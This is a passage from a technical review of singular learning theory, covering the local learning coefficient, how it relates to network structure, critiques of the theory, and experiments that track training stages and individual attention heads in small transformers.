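Every head has these directions, trained or not, so they reflect the width of the interface, not what the head has learned. Training can add more such directions. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a weight matrix with a column of zeros. The layer ignores the corresponding input, so the weights that compute that input can take any value. A head that uses 10 of its 256 channels is therefore more degenerate than one that uses them all.

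Two ways of computing the same function can also differ in degeneracy. For example, suppose a network with two hidden units and four weights outputs a₁tanh(b₁x) + a₂tanh(b₂x), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function. If the correct output is tanh(x), one solution uses a single unit and switches the other off, while another uses two identical units that each contribute half of the output.

| | One unit works, one is off | Two units share the work |
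|---|---|---|
| Weights | a₁ = 1, b₁ = 1, a₂ = 0, b₂ = 2 | a₁ = a₂ = 1/2, b₁ = b₂ = 1 |
| Changes that never raise the loss | any change to b₂ | raising a₁ and lowering a₂ equally |
| Changes that raise it as a fourth power | none | raising b₁ and lowering b₂ equally |
| Changes that raise it as a square | a₁, b₁ and a₂ | a₁ and a₂ together, b₁ and b₂ together |
| Learning coefficient | 3/2 | 5/4 |

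The two solutions give identical outputs for every input, so no behavioural test could separate them, but their learning coefficients differ. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) discusses a related case, in which two networks do equally well on the training data but behave differently on new inputs because their internal algorithms differ. The geometry around each solution might distinguish such networks even though the training loss can't.

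Interpretability researchers need to infer structure from degeneracy, which is harder than the reverse because different structures can produce the same degeneracy. Someone who knew only that a solution's coefficient was 5/4 could not tell that two units were sharing a task.

### Programs as singularities

The relationship is easier to study in ordinary computer programs, whose structure is known exactly. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) uses Turing machines, simple model computers that read and write symbols on a tape. A Turing machine follows a table of rules that lists a symbol to write, a new state and a direction to move for each combination of internal state and current symbol.

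A program written as a table of rules has no loss landscape, because its rules can't change by tiny amounts. Murfet and Troiani create one by running the program on a simulator that sometimes misreads the table. The probabilities of the misreadings serve as the weights, and the correct program is the point where they are all zero. Moving away from that point raises the loss if the misreadings lead to wrong answers.

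For each possible misreading i and input x, let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways that a single such error can make the answer wrong. Murfet and Troiani work with a polynomial that has the same learning coefficient as the loss, and whose second derivatives at the correct program are

2 × the average over inputs of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x)

A misreading that is harmless on its own adds no curvature to the loss. Two misreadings have a nonzero cross term only if some input is vulnerable to both.

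The cross terms can reveal how a program is divided into parts. Suppose a program first classifies each input as one of two types, then applies a separate set of rules to each type. No input uses both sets, so every cross term between them is zero. The classification rules can have cross terms with both sets. The matrix of second derivatives therefore shows two separate modules, each connected to a shared one.

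Redundancy also lowers the upper limit on the learning coefficient. If the program still gives the right answer after any C misreadings from a chosen set of d, the learning coefficient for that set is at most d/(2(C + 1)). Protection against single errors (C = 1) therefore halves the usual limit of d/2. The loss near the correct program is then flatter, rising as a fourth or higher power instead of a square, because it takes at least two errors to produce a wrong answer.

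Murfet and Troiani worked through in full one program that accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains at least one A. The program starts in a "reject" state, moves right when it reads a B, and switches permanently to "accept" when it reads an A. They considered two steps of the program on the six strings of one or two letters. The table allows 30 kinds of misreading, but the loss has curvature in only four directions.

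Of the 30 misreadings, 24 do no damage alone. For example, it makes no difference which symbol the program writes after finding an A. Three of the remaining six affect only the string BA, where the program has to step past the B and then accept the A. One of the three stops it from accepting, and the other two send it the wrong way after the B. Because all three affect the same input, together they contribute one curved direction, and two combinations of them are flat. Following a flat combination would require a negative probability of error, so no actual noisy program lies along it, but the combination still links rules that work together on one task.

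In this example, geometry identifies parts that work together. But the information comes from a 30 × 30 matrix, and a learning coefficient would not contain it. Murfet and Troiani also already knew how the program worked when they interpreted the matrix. When they varied only one entry of the table, the rule for switching to "accept", a second program with different rules had exactly the same curvature as the first.

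The geometry also depends on how the simulator works. If a simulator recognised part of a program and replaced it with a stored table of answers, the structure of that part would not affect the geometry. Murfet and Troiani designed their noise so that each small change corresponds to a meaningful error in the computation. They expect most other ways of making programs continuous to lack such a detailed relationship. Nobody designed neural network weights with this property in mind, so the result shows that geometry can reflect structure, but not that it does so in a transformer.

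There is a second connection between programs and the learning coefficient, through description length. The Solomonoff distribution assigns a probability to data by adding up all the programs that would output it, with each extra bit of program length halving a program's contribution. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, prove that the code length of n examples under this distribution is at most

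nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

where L is the lowest average loss that the statistical model can reach. Their proof constructs one program that chooses weights at random on an ever finer grid and generates data from them. This supports reading λ as a measure of simplicity, but of the whole model's simplicity, with no division into parts.

### What a single total loses

If parts don't interact, their learning coefficients simply add. Suppose a network has two groups of weights, u and v, and its loss is ℓ₁(u) + ℓ₂(v). If the prior also treats the groups independently, the integral inside the free energy, Z, splits into a product:

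Z = Z₁ × Z₂

The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the two λ log n terms add and the total coefficient is λ₁ + λ₂.

A total of 10 could therefore mean 5 for each part, or 9 for one and 1 for the other. If one part's coefficient rises by 3 during training while the other's falls by 3, the total doesn't change. The total also doesn't determine how many directions are involved. Two directions in which the loss rises as w² contribute 1/2 each, and four in which it rises as w⁴ contribute 1/4 each, so both sets give a total of 1.

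Real components interact. An induction head, for instance, is useless without information from a previous-token head. Interaction breaks the addition rule, so the value for two parts together can be more or less than the sum of their separate values. In the table below, u and v are changes to two parts, and the "alone" columns show the result of one change with the other held at zero.

| Loss | Relationship between the parts | λ of u alone | λ of v alone | Sum | λ of both together |
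|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | independent | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | each can compensate for the other | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| u²v² | each is a backup for the other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Compensation makes the sum too high. It occurs whenever one part writes a signal that another reads, because a stronger signal and a less sensitive reader can produce the same result. Backup makes the sum too low. With the loss u²v², damaging either part doesn't change the loss while the other is intact, so measuring or ablating the parts one at a time would suggest that neither matters.

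The losses (u + v)² and u²v² also have the same joint coefficient, 1/2, although their parts are related quite differently. The zero-loss weights form a single line for (u + v)² and two crossing lines for u²v². The multiplicity m distinguishes them, since it is 1 for the single line and 2 for the crossing lines, but the standard LLC estimator doesn't measure m.

### Vaintrob's objection

Dmitry Vaintrob, who has used the LLC estimator with Nina Panickssery to study networks that do modular addition, doubts that singularities explain what the estimator measures. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he accepts that Watanabe's theorems give the right answer with enough data. But he thinks the amount needed could be exponential in the number of weights, in which case real networks would never have that much. He concedes that this worst case is weak evidence by itself, because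 approximations often become accurate with less data than a mathematical guarantee requires.

Vaintrob also points out that a tiny change to the loss can remove a singularity. Adding 0.0001w² to the loss w⁴, for example, raises the true learning coefficient from 1/4 to 1/2. For losses above about 10⁻⁸, the w⁴ term dominates and volume still scales with an exponent of 1/4. Below that, the w² term dominates and the exponent is 1/2. He argues that almost any mismatch between a network and an idealised model of its task will remove singularities in this way, leaving only the degeneracies that the architecture guarantees.

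SLT researchers can reply that the estimator works at a finite temperature. At a high enough temperature, it would return about 1/4 for this loss, which is the useful answer if differences of 10⁻⁸ don't matter. Chen and Murfet's analysis of strong and weak patterns in data supports this kind of reading, which works cleanly here because the loss's two terms matter at very different scales.

Vaintrob's example of low-rank factorisation has no such separation. The task is to write a weight matrix as a product of two smaller ones, and its difficulty depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in each of a set of perpendicular directions. SLT makes a nontrivial prediction if some singular values are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. In real networks, most of them roughly follow a power law, with the i-th largest proportional to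 i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.4, the 100th is 0.158 times the largest and the 1,000th is 0.063 times the largest, and the values decline without a gap. Vaintrob reports that treating the small ones as zero gives the wrong free energy and even the wrong power law. He considers this example especially damaging, but allows that matrix factorisation may be a poor model of learning in general.

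Vaintrob's other main example is modular addition, in which a network learns to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. He cites an experimentally confirmed analysis based on mean-field theory, a physics method for systems with many similar parts. Each neuron's incoming weights behave like a random sample from one fixed distribution, and the network gets approximately correct answers by averaging over many neurons. To first order, the free energy is a fixed amount per neuron. That amount is a numerical integral, whereas SLT's coefficients are always rational numbers, and no basin around a singularity controls the free energy.

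It is also unknown whether singular geometry favours an understandable mechanism in this task. Researchers reverse-engineered trained networks and found that the networks add numbers using waves of particular frequencies. Levine lists as an open problem whether, in a small version of the network, all the exact solutions with the lowest local learning coefficient use one frequency per active neuron. A counterexample would mean that the geometrically simplest solution need not be one that people can read from the weights.

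Vaintrob still sees value in the measurements and praises several experiments by Timaeus, including work on attention heads. He wants researchers to describe their results in terms of free energy, heat capacity and susceptibility (physicists' names for how a system responds to heat and other disturbances), which are meaningful whether or not there is a singularity nearby. If he is right, an LLC could still track a circuit, but a theorem about singularities would not explain why.

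Researchers who use SLT respond that scientists routinely apply asymptotic formulas in statistics and physics far from the limit where they are exact. They think experiments have to settle where SLT's formulas work. Murfet and Troiani call the learning coefficient a starting point, because the smaller terms in the free energy may matter when comparing programs. This is a reasonable defence of using the theory, but anyone who makes it can no longer claim that the theorems alone justify conclusions about a particular network.

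### A network as a collection of circuits

Vaintrob has also proposed an explanation of what the measurements detect. He treats a network as a collection of circuits, using the word loosely for any piece of the algorithm that lowers the loss. In his account, the ratio of the complexity a circuit adds to the amount it reduces the loss acts as that circuit's own learning coefficient, and a low ratio means an efficient circuit.

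For example, suppose memorising one training example has a complexity of 1 and lowers the total loss by 2, while a general method for the whole task has a complexity of 50 and lowers it by 500. The ratios of complexity to loss reduction are 0.5 and 0.1. If a sampler adds noise to the weights, as the LLC estimator does, a circuit survives only while its loss reduction times the inverse temperature β exceeds its complexity. As the temperature rises and β falls, the memorised example disappears at β = 0.5 and the general method at β = 0.1. Training tends to find the least complex circuits first, so it memorises examples before it learns the general method. Vaintrob and Panickssery saw this pattern in modular addition, where the network learned memorisation first and also lost it first as the temperature rose. Their estimated learning coefficients were close to the predicted ratios.

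Measuring at many temperatures might therefore separate circuits that a single total combines. It still wouldn't separate circuits with equal ratios or show which heads or MLP blocks the circuits use. Vaintrob presents the picture as a simplification, because it treats circuits as independent and as either on or off. The induction circuit violates independence, since noise in the previous-token head would also disable the induction head.

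### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

A separate problem is that SLT's theorems describe Bayesian learning, which differs from ordinary training. Gradient descent follows one path from a random starting point and may never come near the solution the posterior favours. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, several of whom developed the methods for applying SLT to neural networks, acknowledge this problem.

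Developers usually train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is noisy because it estimates each gradient from a small batch of data. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out conditions under which SGD approximately samples from a tempered posterior (one with an adjusted temperature). The batches must be much smaller than the dataset, and the noise must change slowly as the weights move. This argument is weaker for degenerate solutions. If the loss on every training example is flat in some direction, every batch gives a gradient of zero in that direction, so SGD adds no noise there. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds equal noise in all directions, so it explores the flat ones freely.

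That difference limits what theorems about SGLD can show. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds that SGLD drifts from less singular solutions toward more singular ones, and that the pull becomes extremely strong near the more singular ones. It also cautions that first principles give little reason to expect the same of ordinary SGD.

*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026) studies SGD directly and models its late stages as diffusion through a porous material. It concludes that if SGD settles into a distribution around a solution, then with reasonable training settings that distribution is effectively a tempered posterior, with limits on which weights SGD can reach. This result describes how SGD moves within a region, but does not explain why it arrived in that region rather than another.

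The gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent matters most for claims about timing. In Bayesian learning, the posterior can shift abruptly from a simple solution to a more accurate and complex one as data accumulate. Murfet argues that, with enough data, the main requirement for such a shift is that the more accurate solution have the higher local learning coefficient. Researchers can check this by estimating both coefficients, even in networks where they can't prove it. Finding a higher coefficient for the more accurate solution would be evidence for a Bayesian transition, but gradient descent might still make its transition for other reasons. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only conjecturally related to the stages seen in SGD training.

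The question is open even for deep linear networks, whose training equations have exact solutions. Their loss falls in steps as they learn stronger patterns before weaker ones. Between steps they stay near saddle points, where the loss is flat but still decreases in some directions. The usual definition of the LLC doesn't apply at a saddle, because the volume of weights with lower or nearly equal loss doesn't shrink to zero. Levine asks mathematicians to find a definition that works there and to prove or disprove that the resulting quantity rises with each drop in the loss.

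Claims about parts can avoid some of this difficulty. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of any point on the training path as its own Bayesian model. Researchers can then use the localized posterior to probe whatever solution training reached, even if a Bayesian learner would have chosen a different one. This justifies measuring the geometry around a trained network, but it doesn't guarantee that the geometry will match the network's heads and circuits.

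## Does a whole-network measurement show when internal structure forms?

A simple way to test whether loss geometry matches a network's parts is to estimate the ordinary LLC, with every weight free to move, at checkpoints throughout training and compare the curve with separate measurements of the parts. Hoogland and colleagues did this for two small transformers, and others have tracked the LLC in networks that sort lists, do modular addition or search a grid for a reward.

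### Reading stages from the curve

Hoogland and colleagues' main language model had two layers of attention heads, no MLP blocks and about 3 million weights. They chose this design because Elhage and Olsson's teams had already explained the induction circuit in such models, so there was a known mechanism to compare with the geometry.

The measurement at each checkpoint used 20 SGLD chains of 200 steps. Reusing the same random noise at every checkpoint made the curve smoother without changing its overall shape. The whole curve took about 200 hours to compute on an A100 GPU.

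They then divided training into stages wherever the LLC curve was briefly flat. The idea comes from Bayesian learning, where the posterior can settle around one solution before moving to another. Their program fitted a smooth curve to the estimates, calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time, and marked a boundary wherever the slope was zero or nearly zero. The boundaries depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of logarithmic time and the tolerance for "nearly zero", but once these are fixed, the procedure needs no further judgement.

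### Five stages in a language model

The procedure found five stages, and Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes in the model during each one.

| Stage | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learned which tokens tend to follow the current token |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It began to use token positions and learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
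| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| LM5 | 17,000 onwards | No significant change found |

For LM1, they compared the model's predictions with the frequencies of token pairs (bigrams) in the training data. The match was closest around the end of the stage, when the model was only 0.3 nats short of the best possible score.

For LM2, the researchers set the positional embedding, which encodes where each token is in the text, to zero. This barely changed the loss before step 900, but raised it by increasing amounts afterwards. They also measured the loss on the last token of 1,000 common short sequences of each length and compared it with the loss at the same position in ordinary text. The comparison matters because a model that was only getting better at using context would improve on both.

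The attention heads were scored on random sequences of tokens for LM3 and LM4. Two first-layer heads attended more and more to the previous token during both stages. In LM4, two second-layer heads developed prefix matching, the attention pattern of an induction head. In-context learning, measured as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, improved at the same time.

The boundaries don't mark exactly when the circuit started and finished forming. In LM2, the heads that later formed the induction circuit began writing to and reading from the same part of the residual stream, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs measurably changed. The previous-token heads were still developing in LM4.

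### How convincing the match is

In this model, the LLC curve shows stage boundaries that are hard to see in the loss curve. Hoogland and colleagues trained the model with five random seeds, and LM1 to LM4 appeared in the LLC curve every time. LM5 was less consistent and split into further stages in three of the five runs. However, the detailed interpretation of the stages comes from one run, so the evidence that they recur is stronger than the evidence that they always correspond to the same circuits.

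The match is also weaker evidence because Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries first and then searched for changes that fitted them. Many internal measurements drift throughout training, so a thorough search would probably find something in almost any interval. A stricter test would be to choose the measurements in advance and check whether they change more sharply at LLC boundaries than at randomly placed ones. However, the search found nothing significant in LM5, which counts in the study's favour.

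At step 900, a one-layer version of the model, like the two-layer model, had learned bigrams and was starting to use token positions and learn common sequences. But this was the one-layer model's second LLC boundary, because its LLC had already peaked and begun to fall around step 400. So two models can go through much the same change at the same time and still have differently shaped LLC curves. Hoogland and colleagues did not closely investigate the fall in the one-layer model's LLC.

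A missing plateau is also not evidence that no structure formed. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to affect the LLC enough to stand out. An abrupt change in the whole network also need not mean that any one head changed abruptly. The induction heads that Singh and colleagues studied developed gradually, and their effects added up.

### A transformer that learns regression

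Hoogland and colleagues repeated the analysis on a transformer with MLP blocks and about 50,000 weights, trained on a task called in-context linear regression. Each training sequence gives examples of an input x, which is a short list of numbers, and an output y. The output is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, plus some noise. The weights in the sum change from one sequence to the next, so the model can only predict y well by working them out from the examples it has seen so far.

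Training again had five stages, LR1 to LR5, and the LLC curves were very similar in all five seeds. In the first 1,000 steps (LR1), the model learned to predict roughly zero, the best guess without using the examples. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000 (LR2), it learned to use the examples while the LLC rose.

From step 40,000 to step 320,000 (LR3 and LR4), the LLC fell substantially. The model kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. During the same period, many weights in the final layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the output, shrank to zero. By the end, the model's output depended on only a handful of the stream's 64 dimensions.

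This collapse plausibly explains part of the fall in the LLC, as Hoogland and colleagues conjecture, because ignoring a dimension leaves the weights that process it free to vary. But the argument strictly requires the collapsed weights to reach exactly zero, and the researchers can't rule out other causes. Some attention heads had also settled into fixed patterns that ignored certain earlier tokens, which may have made other weights irrelevant.

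Curvature was much less informative than the LLC in this model. The Hessian's trace (the sum of its eigenvalues) and its largest eigenvalues showed only one of the four stage boundaries. After about step 20,000, curvature was falling while the LLC was still rising. The ordinary loss clearly showed two boundaries, at the start and end of LR2.

Carroll and colleagues later studied transient structure in regression transformers, which forms during training and then disappears. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* lists their 2025 work among the evidence for transitions in which the LLC rises.

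### Better solutions with a higher LLC

The idea of using the LLC to detect transitions goes back to *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), which studied a much smaller network. The network was an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it. One version compressed six features into two dimensions. The weights for the features form the corners of a polygon, so a researcher can see the internal structure by plotting them.

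During training, the toy model moved abruptly between arrangements. In every transition observed in the six-feature version, the loss fell and the learning coefficient rose. The free energy formula predicts a switch in Bayesian learning for this combination, and the paper's free-energy plots supported such a switch for several of the changes seen in training. The evidence is unusually direct because both the structure and the geometry are known, but the network is tiny.

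*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* extends the theory to networks that learn from rewards. It predicts that training should move from simple policies that perform badly to complex ones that perform well, with the LLC rising as performance suddenly improves. In the experiment, a simulated mouse looked for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. For the LLC measurements, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The LLC calculation replaces the loss with regret, the gap between the policy's average reward and the best possible average reward.

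The mouse's policy typically went through three phases:

| Phase | Behaviour | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

These averages come from 25 independently trained networks. The LLC rose rapidly at the transitions, as predicted, but it also fell slowly during phase 3 in every run, while the policy hardly changed. The study suggests that the network's representation of the same policy was becoming simpler. It identified the phases entirely from the mouse's behaviour, so it provides no direct evidence about which layers or units changed.

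### Structure that forms as the LLC falls

Small transformers that sort lists develop some of their clearest structure while the LLC is falling. In one experiment, a one-layer transformer with two attention heads learned to sort ten numbers between 0 and 50. Once it could sort, its LLC peaked and began to fall around training step 1,000. As the LLC fell, the heads split the range between them, each copying the numbers in its own parts. This division is arguably simpler than having both heads handle every number.

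Variations on the experiment make the link less certain:

- A model with only one head also had a drop in its LLC, though a weaker one, and a single head has no other head to share work with.
- When the training data contained errors, the two heads took on opposite roles instead of dividing up the numbers, and the LLC didn't fall.
- The size of the drop was not proportional to the amount of specialisation.
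- The attention patterns became more sharply defined late in training, long after the LLC had levelled off.

A similar transformer that learned to calculate running totals had no such drop. Its LLC rose and levelled off as accuracy reached 100%, and its heads developed directly into their final form.

The LLC also falls during grokking, in which a network memorises its training data long before it learns to handle new examples. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 53 and averaged the results over 100 seeds. The LLC rose to a peak, then fell as accuracy on new examples rose sharply, well after training accuracy was near perfect. The researchers estimated the LLC from the training data alone, so it gave a sign of generalisation that training accuracy did not.

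However, the trace of the Hessian, a simpler measure of curvature, closely followed the LLC until the end of the transition. After that, the LLC kept falling towards a plateau while the trace began to rise. The LLC was therefore no better than the trace for detecting the onset of generalisation in this task.

The grokking study also derived formulas for the LLC, but these don't straightforwardly predict its fall. With 1,024 hidden units, the formula for memorising gives at most about 27,000, whereas the reference value for a generalising network is about 81,000. The generalising value would drop below 27,000 only if the network effectively used no more than about 340 distinct hidden units. The two formulas aren't strictly comparable, because the one for memorising holds the hidden layer's incoming weights fixed. In the experiments, networks of every width generalised, but the final LLC grew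 in proportion to the number of hidden units, so its value reflects the network's size as much as the method it learned.

It is also unclear which internal event the fall in the LLC reflects. Barez and colleagues explain that, in earlier work on modular addition, the generalising circuit grew gradually during the long plateau, before accuracy on new examples jumped. The network then removed the parts that had memorised the data. A fall in the LLC around the time of the jump might mainly reflect that removal.

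### Why the direction doesn't identify the event

The LLC rises during some changes in structure or behaviour and falls during others.

| Network | Event | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Previous-token heads begin to form | Falls |
| Language model | Induction heads form | Rises |
| Regression transformer | In-context learning develops | Rises |
| Regression transformer | Normalisation weights collapse | Falls |
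| Toy model of superposition | Features move to a more accurate arrangement | Rises |
| List-sorting transformer | Two heads divide up the numbers | Falls |
| Modular addition network | Generalisation replaces memorisation | Falls |
| Gridworld network | A better policy appears | Rises |
| Gridworld network | Final policy stays almost the same | Falls slowly |

Measuring the loss alongside the LLC helps distinguish some of these cases. When the loss drops and the LLC rises, the network has probably become more accurate by becoming more complex. When the LLC falls and the training loss barely changes, the network has probably found a more degenerate way of doing the same thing. Both changes can lower the free energy, which increases with the loss and with the LLC.

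This rule doesn't cover LM3, in which the language model acquired new previous-token heads while its LLC fell. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may explain the fall. Two connected parts can have a combined coefficient lower than the sum of their separate coefficients, as in the earlier example of two weights that can compensate for each other. But nobody has shown that this happened in LM3.

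Falls are also harder to explain in theory. An ideal Bayesian learner would favor the more degenerate of two equally accurate solutions from the start, but gradient descent evidently reaches the less degenerate one first. Hoogland and colleagues describe a full account of these stages as an open problem.

The direction in which the LLC moves also doesn't show whether a change is desirable. A falling LLC came with better performance on new examples in modular addition, but with worse performance on unusually large inputs in the regression transformer. Curves for individual heads can narrow down where a change took place, but researchers have to choose which components to measure in advance.

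### Can the LLC predict a transition?

In their survey, Barez and colleagues object that the evidence for the LLC is largely retrospective, because researchers have detected transitions and matched them to known events after training. They conclude that no one has yet demonstrated that the LLC can predict a transition before it happens, and they make the same criticism of nearly all proposed early-warning signs inside networks.

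The objection is correct about Hoogland and colleagues' method, which can't give advance warning in its present form. A plateau is recognisable only once the curve has moved on, and the smoothing uses checkpoints from both sides of it. The method might still detect a transition soon after it starts, which would help researchers decide when to examine a model more closely. Early detection is a less demanding goal than forecasting, but it also needs a test on a training run whose events the researchers don't yet know.

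The gridworld study comes closer to a real prediction because its theory specified the direction in which the LLC should move. To estimate when the move from phase 1 to phase 2 would occur, the study used a fitted formula based on two training settings instead of the LLC: how often the cheese could be anywhere on the grid, and how far ahead the mouse values rewards. The formula accounted for 99.3% of the variation in timing, with errors of at most 9.1% on the runs used to fit it. In this simple environment, the training settings gave a good estimate of the timing without any geometric measurement.

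Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested a hypothesis borrowed from the chemistry of reaction rates, that the time a network takes to grok depends exponentially on the change in its free energy. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. The relationship had the expected direction but explained little of the variation between runs. A second test on 60 toy models of superposition was inconclusive, and the direction of the trend reversed with a different method of detecting transitions. Even a strong relationship could not have been used to predict when a network will grok, because calculating the change in free energy requires the LLC from after the network has grokked.

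Other methods can forecast when abilities will emerge. The survey by Barez and colleagues describes one that fine-tunes small models on a task and measures how much sooner the ability appears. Researchers can then predict whether the ability will have emerged in models trained with up to four times as much computation. The survey also describes POLCA, which detects changes that the overall loss hides by grouping training examples whose losses change in similar ways. Like the LLC, POLCA doesn't require researchers to know the mechanism beforehand, and its groups also give some indication of what the model has learned.

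A fair prospective test of the LLC would compare it with such methods. Researchers could fix all the smoothing and sampling choices on one training run, then monitor a new run with a different seed and record when they think each transition happens before scoring any heads. They could apply the same rule to the loss and to curvature, and count both false alarms and missed transitions. The five-seed experiments suggest that the language model would go through LM1 to LM4 again, so a small model would be enough to test whether the LLC gives an earlier or more reliable signal than the alternatives.

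## What does the learning coefficient show when it is restricted to one component?

The whole-network LLC can suggest when something changed but not where in the network. Wang and colleagues therefore estimated refined LLCs for all 16 attention heads of the two-layer language model that Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages LM1 to LM5.

### Freezing the rest of the network

Split the trained weights into v\*, which belong to the chosen component, and u\*, which are all the others. Hold u\* fixed and consider only settings of v close to v\*. Let vol(ε) be the volume of those settings for which the loss on a dataset q stays within ε of the trained network's loss. The refined LLC is

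λ(v\*; q) = −lim log₂ [vol(ε/2) / vol(ε)] as ε → 0

If the volume is proportional to ε^λ, halving ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so the formula gives λ. When only the component's weights can vary and the data is the original training data, the result is a weight-refined LLC. When all the weights can vary but the dataset is different, it is a data-refined LLC.

Estimating an rLLC takes two changes to the usual SGLD procedure. The program discards the part of each update that would move a frozen weight, and it draws the batches for both the updates and the average loss from the chosen dataset. Wang and colleagues ran four chains of 200 steps for each estimate, with nβ = 30 and a spring stiffness γ of 200. At that stiffness, a weight that the data don't constrain at all moves about 1/√200, or 0.07, from its trained value.

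All 16 heads have the same shape, and so the same built-in freedom to trade off one matrix against another. Differences between their rLLCs therefore come from training. But a head's rLLC also depends on the frozen weights. If another head can do the same job, the rLLC can be low even though the head contains a working mechanism.

### Sorting the heads by what they do

To test whether the rLLC reflects function, Wang and colleagues needed to know what each head did. They identified the previous-token, current-token and induction heads mainly from their attention patterns. They also replaced each head's output with its average and, in a sample of 100,000 texts, found the 1,000 predictions whose loss rose most. A program sorted these predictions by type of pattern, and the researchers read many of them.

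Most heads predict multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that may have gaps, such as "prevent ... from". The labels below have the form layer:head, with both numbers counted from zero.

| Type | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | Attend to the token just before the current one |
| Current-token | 0:5 | Attends almost entirely to the current token; its purpose is only partly understood |
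| Induction | 1:6, 1:7 | Continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text |
| Multigram | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 0:7 and 1:0 to 1:5 | Predict common sequences |

Three of the multigram heads specialise in patterns with an opening and a closing part. Head 1:5 predicts closing brackets and quotation marks, head 0:7 supports the same kind of prediction, and head 1:3 completes pairs of words such as "neither ... nor".

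### Heads of the same type have similar curves

The heads' weight-refined LLC curves start out similar and diverge during training. Wang and colleagues grouped the curves in each of the two layers separately using K-means, an algorithm that puts nearby curves in the same cluster.

In layer 1, the clusters match the heads' functions very well. With two clusters, the algorithm put both induction heads in one and all six multigram heads in the other. There are 28 ways to choose two heads out of eight, so a random split of this size would be right about 4% of the time. With four clusters, the algorithm divided the multigram heads into three pairs, one of them 1:3 and 1:5, which match opening and closing patterns. The other pairs didn't correspond to any obvious difference in function.

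The heads in layer 0 cluster less neatly. With two clusters, multigram head 0:0 joined the previous-token and current-token heads. With three, either 0:0 or the current-token head split off, depending on the algorithm. Head 0:0 developed unusually. At step 8,500 it spread its attention over the spaces in the preceding text, and only later became an ordinary multigram head. Its odd position may therefore reflect a real difference, but the clusters alone would not show what that difference was.

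The researchers also had some freedom in producing this match. They chose the number of clusters by looking at the curves, and they gave the algorithm each head's curve on computer code as well as its curve on general text. Standard scores for judging clusters were of little use with only eight curves per layer. Four clustering methods largely agreed, though, which supports the result.

Wang and colleagues report that they needed the whole rLLC curve over training, and could not have clustered the heads confidently from the final values alone. The analysis therefore can't be repeated on a network whose earlier checkpoints are unavailable. The clusters also don't show what the heads do. They indicate that heads 1:6 and 1:7 are alike, but establishing that both are induction heads required attention patterns and ablation.

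### Higher values go with more memorised patterns

Among the multigram heads, the final rLLC rises with the number of patterns a head has memorised. Wang and colleagues counted the distinct patterns among each head's 1,000 most affected predictions. The layer 1 heads that follow a compact rule, such as induction or bracket matching, had lower rLLCs than the heads that store long lists of phrases.

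This agrees with the idea that the learning coefficient measures description length, since a rule takes fewer bits to write down than a list. That agreement was not guaranteed, because Lau and colleagues' contrived one-weight network has a low coefficient at the point where it computes a complicated lookup table. Results from other networks also give some support. Hoogland told Filan that Panickssery and Vaintrob had found a clean correlation between the learning coefficient and the size of the task a network had to memorise.

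The counts are rough, however. No head can score above 1,000, and the program recognised skip n-grams (sequences with gaps) only if they were on a list the researchers had compiled. A head that contributes slightly to thousands of phrases could look simpler than it is. The correlation is based on only 11 heads from a single network.

### Measuring the same heads on code

Changing the dataset while leaving all the weights free adds little information about individual components. Wang and colleagues tried children's stories, Wikipedia text, scientific abstracts, several human languages and code. Only code gave a curve with a clearly different shape, while the others were mostly copies of the original LLC curve, shifted up or down.

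Code was much more informative when Wang and colleagues also restricted the measurement to single heads. They expected the induction heads' rLLCs to rise on code, because programs repeat variable names and syntax, which should make induction more useful. They expected the layer 1 multigram heads' rLLCs to fall, because many of the English phrases that multigram heads have memorised should be rare in code. Both predictions were correct. The two induction heads with otherwise nearly equal rLLCs also differed on code, where 1:6 was well above 1:7.

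The code measurements also showed that the two induction heads formed at different times. The curve for 1:7 peaked several thousand training steps before the curve for 1:6. To check this, Wang and colleagues ablated each head in turn and measured how in-context learning developed. In both cases, it improved around the time the remaining head's curve peaked. The whole-network LLC combines both events in stage LM4, so restricting it added information about their timing.

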